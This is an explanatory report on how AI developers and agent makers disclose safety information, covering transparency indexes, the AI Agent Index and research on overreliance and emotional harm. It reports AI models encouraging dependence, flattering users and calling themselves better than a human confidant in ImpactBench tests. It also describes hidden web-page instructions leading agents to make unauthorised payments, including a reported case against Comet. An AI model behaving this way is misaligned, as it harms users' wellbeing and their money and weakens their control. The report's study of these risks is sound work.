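Mistral's drop of 37 points, the largest of all, is harder to interpret because the company changed its product as well as its disclosures. Its 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and its 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights Mistral doesn't release. Wan and colleagues present all these cases as examples and don't give a total, so it is unclear how much of the fall such withdrawals explain.

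Disclosure improved in at least one area, the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues had found nothing public on this from 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because the Index team had asked. The two groups of companies are not the same, but the new answers weaken the argument that companies can't discuss their protections without helping thieves.

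### Shared benchmarks in the AI Index

Stanford HAI measured the gap by recording which results the developers of seven well-known models had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test that anyone can run on different models. The capability benchmarks include MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The responsible-AI benchmarks include BBQ for bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, and StrongREJECT for resistance to harmful requests.

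| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All seven, out of 63** | **36** | **5** |

Developers reported 57% of the possible capability results and 8% of the possible responsible-AI results. The size of the gap depends partly on which benchmarks Stanford HAI put on each list. It could choose capability benchmarks that were already standard in the industry, but responsible AI has no such standard, so almost any list of nine tests would have had many blanks. Grok 4.1 has no results on either list, so its blanks don't show that xAI favours capability over safety.

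A developer with a blank on the second list may still have done safety testing. Stanford HAI notes that leading developers run their own evaluations, including red teaming and alignment tests, but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. OpenAI has only one entry for GPT-5.2, but it was one of the four companies to earn the Transparency Index's point for risk evaluation, which it received for an earlier model, o3. Gemini 3 has no entries, although Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework.

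The companies that test most have largely replaced shared tests with in-house ones. This explains the other blank entries less well. In the Transparency Index, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI earned no point for publishing risk results with their models, and together they have only one entry on Stanford HAI's responsible-AI list. They may have run private tests, but neither source contains evidence of this.

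In-house tests let a developer target a particular danger and keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in training data. But if each company writes its own tests, readers can't tell whether one model refuses more harmful requests than another or was just given requests that are easier to refuse. Part of the difficulty is that the right measure can depend on how a model is used. Stanford HAI points out that a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Resistance to harmful requests is much easier to compare across models, but developers still report it inconsistently.

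### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

Other assessors grade what companies do as well as what they publish. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

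Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. They worked from written grading scales, but each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Readers can see how far the two scorers in the Transparency Index disagreed, but not how far these experts did, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

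In the Future of Life Institute's grade table, Anthropic came first overall with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than on risk assessment, which covers how thoroughly they test their models and let outsiders check the results. Anthropic, for instance, received a B+ for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment. Meta, the exception, received a D+ for both.

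The information-sharing domain covers more than disclosure, so this comparison doesn't by itself show that companies share information better than they assess risks. Its ten indicators include whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice, endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely, and answered the Institute's survey. A company could therefore disclose a lot about its tests and still lose marks for its policy positions.

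The survey also makes changes over time hard to interpret. Five companies answered it for the previous edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a win for transparency. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The experts may have seen worse practices, or the company may have given them less information about practices that had not changed. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, but it kept 35 old ones, so it changed far less than the Transparency Index did.

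Expert grading can capture things that a count of disclosures would miss. For example, a company that replaces a strict policy with a looser one may lose no disclosure points if it publishes the new text in full. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development in dangerous circumstances.

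### What a disclosure score cannot show

Developers earn a disclosure point for publishing a result, whether it is good or bad. The invented company Larkfield published a test in which its AI travel agent made an unauthorised payment on nine of 500 web pages. Larkfield would have earned the same credit on a yes-or-no indicator if the figure had been 400. This is sensible for a measure of openness, since penalising bad results would encourage companies to hide them, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a model is safe.

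Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. In 2025 the Transparency Index team gave companies example answers for the first time, and IBM's reports follow their format on almost every indicator. On risk evaluation, IBM listed scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, such as deception and violence, which is much more useful than a link to a long technical report. Readers still need to check which model such figures refer to, because the ones Wan and colleagues quote are labelled Granite 3.0, while the model they scored is Granite 3.3.

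An index that scores one flagship model per company will miss problems with the company's other models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune, the company said the model was "not a frontier model" while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. The Transparency Index covers o3 for that year, so the missing report did not affect OpenAI's score.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model, and their results don't always match the disclosure rankings. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from AIR-Bench, a Stanford safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, where 1 is the best score. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74 and Meta's Llama 4 at 0.71, although Alibaba had earned none of the Transparency Index's five points for risks and had a lower total than Google or Meta.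 DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.48, although DeepSeek had disclosed more than Alibaba overall.

Disclosure and benchmark performance are somewhat related. Anthropic, which discloses the most of these companies, also did well with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.90), and xAI came last on both. But a single benchmark covers only some kinds of harm, and several of the models tested differ from those in the Transparency Index.

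Assessors have to rely on what a company tells them about practices that outsiders can't test, such as its internal security or its monitoring of how staff use AI. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety practice.

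## What makers of AI agents disclose about safety and human control

The indexes described so far score companies or the models they train. Many people now use those models through AI agents, which are often sold by companies that did not train the underlying model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the fullest survey of what agent makers disclose. It describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

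### Why a model's card does not cover the agent

A product maker turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and a way of planning, and each of these can change what the system does. Suppose the model inside Waypoint, Larkfield's fictional travel agent, sometimes obeys instructions hidden on a web page. In a chatbot, this weakness might produce a strange answer, but Waypoint has a payment tool, so it can cost a traveller money. If Waypoint also has a memory, an instruction it saves could affect a booking months later.

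Permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do. An agent that can only read a calendar is less dangerous than one that can delete it, even if both run on the same model. Planning matters because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model has 99% accuracy on a test of single web pages and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of misreading at least one page during a booking that takes 30 pages.

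The product maker can also make an agent safer than the model alone, for instance by requiring approval before each payment or running the agent in a sandbox. A model's card may therefore overstate or understate the risk of a particular product.

OpenAI acknowledged in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations "treated models like chatbots". Model developers have since published more tests of their models acting as agents, as Anthropic does in its system cards. But Anthropic chose the tools and permissions for those tests, and a company that builds on the model may choose different ones.

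Some product makers still refer buyers to the underlying model's system card. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to businesses, cites Anthropic's system card as its source on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in its Build Agent tool. The tool uses the model to reason, plan, call tools and write code, and ServiceNow has not fine-tuned it. Buyers can learn about the model from Anthropic, but they also need to know which systems ServiceNow lets it change and what happens when it makes a wrong change.

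### How the Index team chose and described the agents

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate agents, found mainly with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a broad goal, change things outside the conversation, and handle many kinds of task. It also needed a large audience, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry groups or sets of commitments. The public had to be able to use it without engineering skills.

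These rules exclude specialised agents, such as GitHub Copilot, and agents that companies use only internally. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for coding, but it qualified because it can do general tasks by writing code. The final 30 are 12 chat agents, five browser agents, and 13 enterprise agents, which automate work such as sales and customer support.

The team recorded 45 fields of information on each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, for a total of 1,350. Four fields record why the agent qualified. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields, each covering the same ones for every agent, which helped keep the standard consistent. A colleague reviewed every entry, and the researchers discussed and resolved 37 discrepancies.

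The team used only public information, such as manuals, policies and demonstrations. Where possible, they opened accounts to look at an agent's controls, but they ran no experiments on agents' behaviour. The Index can therefore show that a company describes a defence against hidden instructions, but not whether the defence works.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies' corrections raised scores in the Transparency Index considerably, so more replies would probably have closed some of the gaps in the Agent Index.

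An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and also found that developers disclosed plenty about capabilities and little about safety. Comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved, because the later one covers different agents and keeps only nine fields unchanged. Academic groups built some of the agents in the earlier edition, and these groups were more willing to answer questions.

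### What the safety fields contain

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the developer's own safety results
- outside testing
- benchmark scores
- schemes for reporting vulnerabilities
- known incidents

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). The comparison is a little unfair because the other entries include basic facts, such as an agent's name or website, that are almost certain to be public, but the difference is still very large.

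The 56% is harder to interpret because the last field on the list, known incidents, appears to count as missing information when an agent has had none. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its entry for incidents is a cyber espionage campaign. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry has information in seven fields and "None found" for incidents, so OpenAI's product seems to have fallen short of eight because no incidents had been reported. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks may have the same cause. Without the incidents field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries (54%) would still be blank.

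The counts for test results are easier to interpret. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the team found no information about outside testing. Developers reported capability benchmarks for only nine agents. Almost all the model developers in the Transparency Index published capability results, but the makers of most agents published neither capability nor safety results. Agent makers disclose more about capability than safety mainly because they describe more fully what the product does.

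Developers published general policies more often than results. Half of the agents were covered by a published safety framework, and all but five had documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2, which covers the security of customers' data. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer calls the imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing".

The amount of missing information varied by type of agent. The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

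| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, 3–5 in operation | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Chat agents as a group have the most safety information, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of them and already write long documents about their models. But the two agents with the least, from Moonshot AI and Manus, are also chat agents, and each had information in only one of the eight fields.

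Makers of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents have guardrails that customers can configure but no documented sandboxing. A data security certificate is useful to buyers, but it doesn't measure how often an agent makes mistakes, such as sending the wrong email.

The order of the bottom two categories is unreliable. When the University of Cambridge announced the results in February 2026, browser agents had the most missing safety information, at 64%, compared with 63% for enterprise agents. The order reversed when Staufer and colleagues revised their paper in May. There are only five browser agents, so a single entry changes their percentage by 2.5 points.

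Chinese companies made five of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of the five. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents published only in Mandarin, so the team is less likely to have missed a framework because of language. The team still cautions that the companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

### Four agent-specific system cards, or two

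In most of their paper, Staufer and colleagues list four systems with agent-specific system cards, namely ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in a case study, they say only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. They don't explain the difference, though their entry for Claude Code suggests a reason.

Claude Code's entry cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than a card of its own for the risks evaluated, the safety results, the outside testing and the benchmarks. That card has a section on agentic misuse. The count of four therefore seems to include agent tests reported in a model's card, whereas the count of two includes only separate documents. The team's instructions said not to count evaluations of a model alone unless the developer put them in the context of the agent. It is debatable whether the Opus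 card meets that condition, and half of the safety entries for the best-documented agent in the Index depend on that card.

The Google document is also a doubtful case. Google calls it a "System Card" in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, but its title is *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*. It covers a model that developers can use to build agents, not one of the 30 products. The Index team recorded it under Google's Gemini chat product, and the AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry takes its safety results from tests of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

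The clearest example is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which the company published the day the product came out. It describes the agent as a model combined with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI tested the agent on hidden instructions and harmful requests, and for biological, cyber and autonomy risks.

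The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that, of 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, only four "disclose any agentic safety evaluations". This wording is the safer way to cite the figure because it avoids the question of what counts as a card. Fewer than four of the agents have a document about the whole product, including its tools and controls.

### Approving, watching and stopping an agent

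Companies document interaction safeguards, the controls a person has over an agent, more often than they publish safety results. Most of the published detail is about when the agent asks for permission. Three command-line agents require confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk points such as logging in or paying.

Whether an agent asks for approval may depend on its settings. By default, Claude Code can read files in its starting folder but needs permission to edit them. If the user turns on automatic approval, it can take several steps without asking. Users of the same product may therefore have quite different protection, and a description of the default settings does not cover those who change them.

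Users can also watch some agents at work. Ten of the 30 agents show their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions, and six show a summary of their reasoning but no detailed record. Five offer a "watch mode", in which a person supervises critical actions as they happen. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can follow an individual run. Being able to do so matters more for these agents than for chatbots, because an incoming email or a database change may start a run when nobody is at the screen.

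Companies document a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others work autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some enterprise platforms, the customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An administrator may hesitate to do either if only one agent is misbehaving and the others are answering customers.

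The ability to stop an agent can also give users less control than it suggests. According to the paper, users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, can't easily step in or steer it once it has started. Yet the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry states that users can pause or stop the agent at any time. Both may be true if users can abandon a task but not correct it partway through. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

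### Telling people and websites that an agent is an AI

An agent may write to people who never chose to use it, such as a customer with a complaint or a seller on an auction site. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no documented default for telling users or others that they are dealing with an AI. Only three support watermarks on the images or other media they generate.

Enterprise companies often leave this duty to their customers. Salesforce (2025) requires customers to tell end users when they are interacting directly with an automated system, such as its Agentforce agents, unless a human is in the loop. Unlike a notice that appears automatically, this rule makes the customer responsible, so a small business could break it by not reading the policy.

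Websites can also have trouble recognizing agents. A browser normally identifies itself with a short piece of text called a user-agent string, which other software can copy. The makers of seven agents publish stable strings and the internet addresses their agents use, so a website can check both. Six agents use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors.

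ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that cryptographically signs its requests. A website can check each signature against a public key from OpenAI, then block the agent, allow it, or keep a reliable record of what it did. The signature matters because ChatGPT Agent, too, may send a user-agent string that resembles Chrome's.

Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". On that view, the agent need not follow robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should not access. The argument is reasonable for a single page that a person could have opened. It is weaker for an agent that buys things, because the seller may want to know who or what is placing the order. Amazon threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet to identify itself.

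### What "None found" means

A confirmed "None" means that an agent lacks a feature, but "None found" can also mean that its maker never described the feature or described it somewhere the team didn't look, as happened in the searches for the Transparency Index.

Missing documentation of a safety feature is stronger evidence that the feature doesn't exist when the company would gain by disclosing it. An approval step before payments is a selling point, so a company that has one will probably mention it. A company has less reason to describe its sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer, since few customers ask and attackers might benefit. Missing documentation is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that an agent lacks an approval step than that it lacks a sandbox, although it proves neither.

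Companies had a month, including the winter holidays, to correct the blanks, but they were not required to reply. Their silence is therefore little evidence that they lack a safeguard, since they may just have been too busy to answer.

The third label, "Not applicable", should mean that a field is irrelevant to the agent. The team used it for Comet's approval requirements, although Perplexity advertises Comet for jobs such as ordering groceries, where approval is plainly relevant. Elsewhere in the entry, the team says they hadn't seen Comet ask for approval. They weren't testing systematically, so this doesn't confirm that Comet never asks.

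Someone choosing an agent may make the same decision whether a safety feature is missing or just undisclosed. A hospital, for example, can't plan to use an emergency stop if it can't find out whether the agent has one. But if the feature is listed as "None found", the hospital can ask the maker about it.

### Who is responsible for what

An agent can have several suppliers. A model developer trains the model, a product maker adds tools and controls, and a customer may decide what the agent does and when it needs permission. Staufer and colleagues compared three products in which different companies fill these roles.

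| | ChatGPT Agent | Comet | Breeze Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Unclear to the Index team | OpenAI |
| Product maker | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot |
| Autonomy | Levels 2–4 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–3 during design, up to 5 in operation |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI | The user's browser | HubSpot's databases and tools |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | Marked "Not applicable" | On by default, and the customer can change it |
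| Published safety tests of the agent | Yes | None found | A penetration test, without method or results |

OpenAI controls both the model and the product, so it can test them together and add safeguards to either. It trained ChatGPT Agent to resist hidden instructions and launched it with memory switched off. As a precaution, it also applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also tested the agent. The paper lists three agents with documented outside testing and leaves out ChatGPT Agent. That count looks slightly too low, because the product's entry describes SecureBio's work.

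This arrangement makes it clear whom to ask about a failure, but OpenAI doesn't control the websites the agent visits or the user's files it may connect to. Users can also ask a simple question or start a task with real consequences in the same chat window, and they may not notice when they have moved from one to the other.

The Index could not establish which models Perplexity's Comet agent uses, so a reader can't tell which model card applies. It also found no sandboxing, internal safety results or outside tests for the agent itself. Perplexity has published research on defending browsers against hidden instructions and runs a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, but security researchers found in 2025 that a malicious web page could give Comet commands. Perplexity's research describes a method of defence, but a user would want to know how often Comet still fails with it in place.

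Three parties share responsibility for Breeze. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the tools and filters, and the customer fills in templates, sets triggers and chooses which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model. If a firm's complaints agent offers refunds the firm never authorised, the model may have misread the complaint, HubSpot's tool may have allowed too much, or the firm may have removed the approval step. Public documents from any one of the three would cover only part of the system.

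Mistakes by some of HubSpot's Breeze agents can affect people outside the company using them. HubSpot's product page for *Breeze Agents* lists one that handles customers' support tickets and another that contacts potential buyers. Staufer and colleagues suggest that Breeze's focus on internal databases creates a natural sandbox, which is true of an agent that tidies up customer records but less so of these two.

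### What makers have published since the Index

The Index is almost a year old, and HubSpot has since described its controls more fully. In April 2026 its director of product, George Davis, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that with its sales agent "nothing goes to a prospect until a rep reviews and approves it". According to the company's help page *Use tools in Breeze studio*, updated in July, tools that take actions require permission by default, but a customer who adds such a tool to an agent can turn off the switch labelled "Review before running this tool".

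Davis was talking about one agent, so the two statements don't conflict, but a buyer who had read only the interview might assume that a person always reviews what Breeze does. HubSpot also tells customers that they are "always in control" of the agents because they set the rules. This accurately describes who is responsible, but it offers little protection to a customer who sets a bad rule. The claim also leaves unclear whether someone can stop an agent in the middle of a task, the feature that the Index team couldn't find.

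HubSpot's page on Breeze Agents names three security frameworks beside each of 14 agents, including one framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This identifies the lists of risks that HubSpot used, which may help a buyer's compliance team. The team can't learn from the frameworks' names how an agent performed against any of those risks.

Other makers have begun to publish cards for products as well as models. Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, is part of a series meant to explain an application's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. Okta, which sells login-management software and is not in the Index, issued the *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026) for a set of agents that help administrators. The company cautions that its model cards "are not intended to be technical reports", so buyers who want failure rates may need to ask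 for a different document.

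## Missing safeguards against overreliance and emotional harm

Overreliance means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the user's interests warrant. Examples include a patient who follows a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, a person who lets a chatbot make every decision, and someone who depends on one for comfort, talking to it each night instead of seeing friends. Approval steps and stop buttons limit what an AI agent can do to someone's money or files, but they do little to protect these users.

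*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, distinguishes two emotional problems that can occur independently. Emotional overreliance is a pattern of behaviour, such as turning to a chatbot whenever one is upset. Relational harm is the damage that can follow when someone treats the system as a partner or friend.

Critics often call safeguards against overreliance and emotional harm "missing", which can mean three things. If a companion app ought to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, for example, the company may never have built the referral, may have built it without testing whether it appears when someone needs it, or may have tested it and kept the results private. In the first case the company has to build the referral, in the second it has to test it, and in the third it only has to publish the results it already has. Much of the research cited on this subject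 can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### What developers and large companies mention

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. A keyword search found a section on risks in 64,116 of them (14%), but 52,983 of these sections still contained the template's request for details instead of an answer. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risks.

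Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to find 37,401 mentions of risk in those cards. Removing repeats left 2,863 distinct risks. GPT-4o also sorted the mentions into categories, and its choices matched a person's on 84% of a sample of 50. The team then compared the developers' mentions with 967 risks that researchers had identified and 869 incidents from a database built on news reports.

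| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |

The 0.6% is about 220 mentions, including text that developers copied from one another's cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, and Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook such harms. Their figures support this conclusion much better for developers than for researchers, whose 17% for malicious use is not far below the 22% in the incident database.

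The incident figure for overreliance is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because dependence grows slowly and rarely makes the news. The developers' figure is also easy to misread, because someone who uploads an image classifier has no reason to discuss emotional dependence, and a language model's card may leave out the safeguards that a product maker adds. Developers in the catalogue seldom name the risk, which is compatible with all three meanings of "missing".

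*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of acknowledgement from the world's largest companies, nearly all of which use AI in their business or products. It covered the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. The team searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for mentions of 24 AI risks. A language model coded the passages and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed, even if it didn't describe a response.

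Six of the 100 largest companies acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, a category that includes emotional dependence, while 41 acknowledged discrimination and 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 1.5% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use (95% confidence interval, 0.6% to 5.5%). Even among top-100 companies in sectors that experts had rated extremely vulnerable to overreliance, 13% mentioned it.

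The sample includes Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded when the team chose it. The study therefore provides little information about some of the most widely used chatbots. It is more informative about businesses that deploy AI, whose staff and customers can also trust AI too much.

Saeri and colleagues wanted to match each company's safeguards to the risks they addressed. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one safeguard, but they so rarely said which risk it was for that the team gave up on matching them. One of those companies could therefore have a working safeguard against overreliance without readers being able to tell.

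### Why ordinary safety tests miss emotional harm

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional harm is a missing part of AI safety. Its argument is that emotions affect what people notice, want and believe, so a system that engages with someone's emotions for months can change how that person judges their own life, even if each of its answers is accurate and polite.

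They describe three kinds of harm. A user's emotional responses may gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than the user's own experience. A system may misread the emotions of whole groups, for instance by wrongly attributing anger to Black people. Attachment to a system may weaken a user's relationships with other people, harming some who have never used it.

Standard safety tests check single answers for false, dangerous or offensive content, so they miss gradual changes in which each answer passes on its own. Ifländer and colleagues cite a review of 144 open safety datasets that found little coverage of emotional harm. This supports the claim that safeguards against such harm go untested, at least in public tests. They also argue that training works against these safeguards, because the people who rate answers tend to reward warmth and agreement. That is a reason to expect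 that companies have not built the safeguards in, but Ifländer and colleagues did not survey products to check.

Their definition counts an emotional harm whether or not the person recognises it, which makes sense for gradual changes. But it gives testers little help in deciding when a chatbot has harmed a user who is happy with it.

Longer studies can measure some of these effects directly. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, describes trials of three to twelve weeks that tracked outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence. Such trials can show what a chatbot's behaviour causes, but some participants drop out, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations.

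*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers questioned participants on two occasions, which gives some indication of what came first. But something else, such as a bereavement, could have led people both to use the chatbot more and to feel worse.

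### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models treat the people who use them. It drew on 26 benchmarks to define 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. Some behaviours are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and others are undesirable, such as claiming to love the user.

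For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with instructions to push the other model towards failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both, then wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". It is hard to decide what counts as overreliance, partly because some users would consider this good service.

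The results on relationships were uneven. Each metric in the table below is based on 60 conversations, so the lowest figure represents a single success.

| Behaviour | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Dealt constructively with an underlying grievance or need | 98.3% |
| Coached the user on protective boundaries and confiding in trusted people | 93.3% |
| Avoided excessive flattery | 36.7% |
| Avoided encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
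| Avoided pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Avoided inviting the user to keep talking | 1.7% |

One conversation shows how a model can admit its limits and still encourage dependence. A simulated user complained that their sister had given unwanted advice when they talked about stress at work. The user then asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did. The model at first distinguished its responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it offered "100% focus" and called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", despite having disclosed that it lacked human empathy.

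These failure rates do not describe ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to cause failures. The grading is also open to question. GPT-5.6 Luna graded a set of models that included itself and came second overall, behind another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. On four metrics that several outside experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the automatic judge in 83.3% of cases. In 20 of 33 assessments, experts found that the example conversations adequately tested the metric.

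ImpactBench comes closest to showing that a safeguard is absent, because it tests models' behaviour rather than documents. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the models by themselves, and a finished product may add instructions, filters or a special mode for children. Still, the low scores mean a company building a companion app can't assume the model will provide these safeguards.

### Protecting groups or responding to situations

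Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object both to restricting emotional conversation for everyone and to restricting it only for groups such as children. A general restriction takes support away from isolated people who benefit from it, including some students who credited a companion chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts. Xu and colleagues expect many of those who lose access to move to less regulated systems.

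Xu and colleagues object to group rules because vulnerability changes. A divorce or a diagnosis can make a resilient person vulnerable within months without placing them in any group on a regulator's list. They also ask which rule should apply to a 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The strictest rule could cut off support that this person needs.

Under one proposal, a system would respond to five types of "vulnerability situations": physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. A situation depends on the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the user's relationship with the system is developing, and product features such as memory. In an acute physical emergency, the system should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and tell the user how to get emergency help. In a relational situation, it should avoid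 endearments and claims of special understanding, and should not penalise the user for leaving.

Seven principles guide these responses. The system should avoid harm, do good, treat people fairly, support their own decisions, respect them, strengthen their ties with other people, and give extra protection to groups at higher risk. Belonging to such a group raises a user's starting level of protection but does not decide the response by itself. Xu and colleagues also want the system to infer no more about a user than it needs, and to stop using each assessment once the situation has passed.

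That last requirement is hard to combine with the rest. Xu and colleagues say that unhealthy attachment shows up across many conversations, not in any single one. A system that forgets its assessments would have trouble detecting it, but one that keeps them would build the lasting profile the researchers want to prevent. They make an ethical argument and do not test a system that follows it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

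AI-status notices can help people who don't know they are talking to a machine, although Ifländer and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which some people still mistook a chatbot for a human after an explicit notice. The case for using notices to prevent emotional attachment is weaker. The same paper cites experiments in which users of a companion app felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend. Those users presumably already knew it was software, so a notice would have told them nothing new.

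**Break reminders** have the least evidence. The Google-led team of Mitchell and colleagues describes multi-week trials, but none tested a break reminder. A reminder that appears after a long session would miss someone who opens an app for ten minutes at a time throughout the day. It would also have to compete with the chatbot's invitations to keep talking, which the models in ImpactBench made in 59 of 60 conversations.

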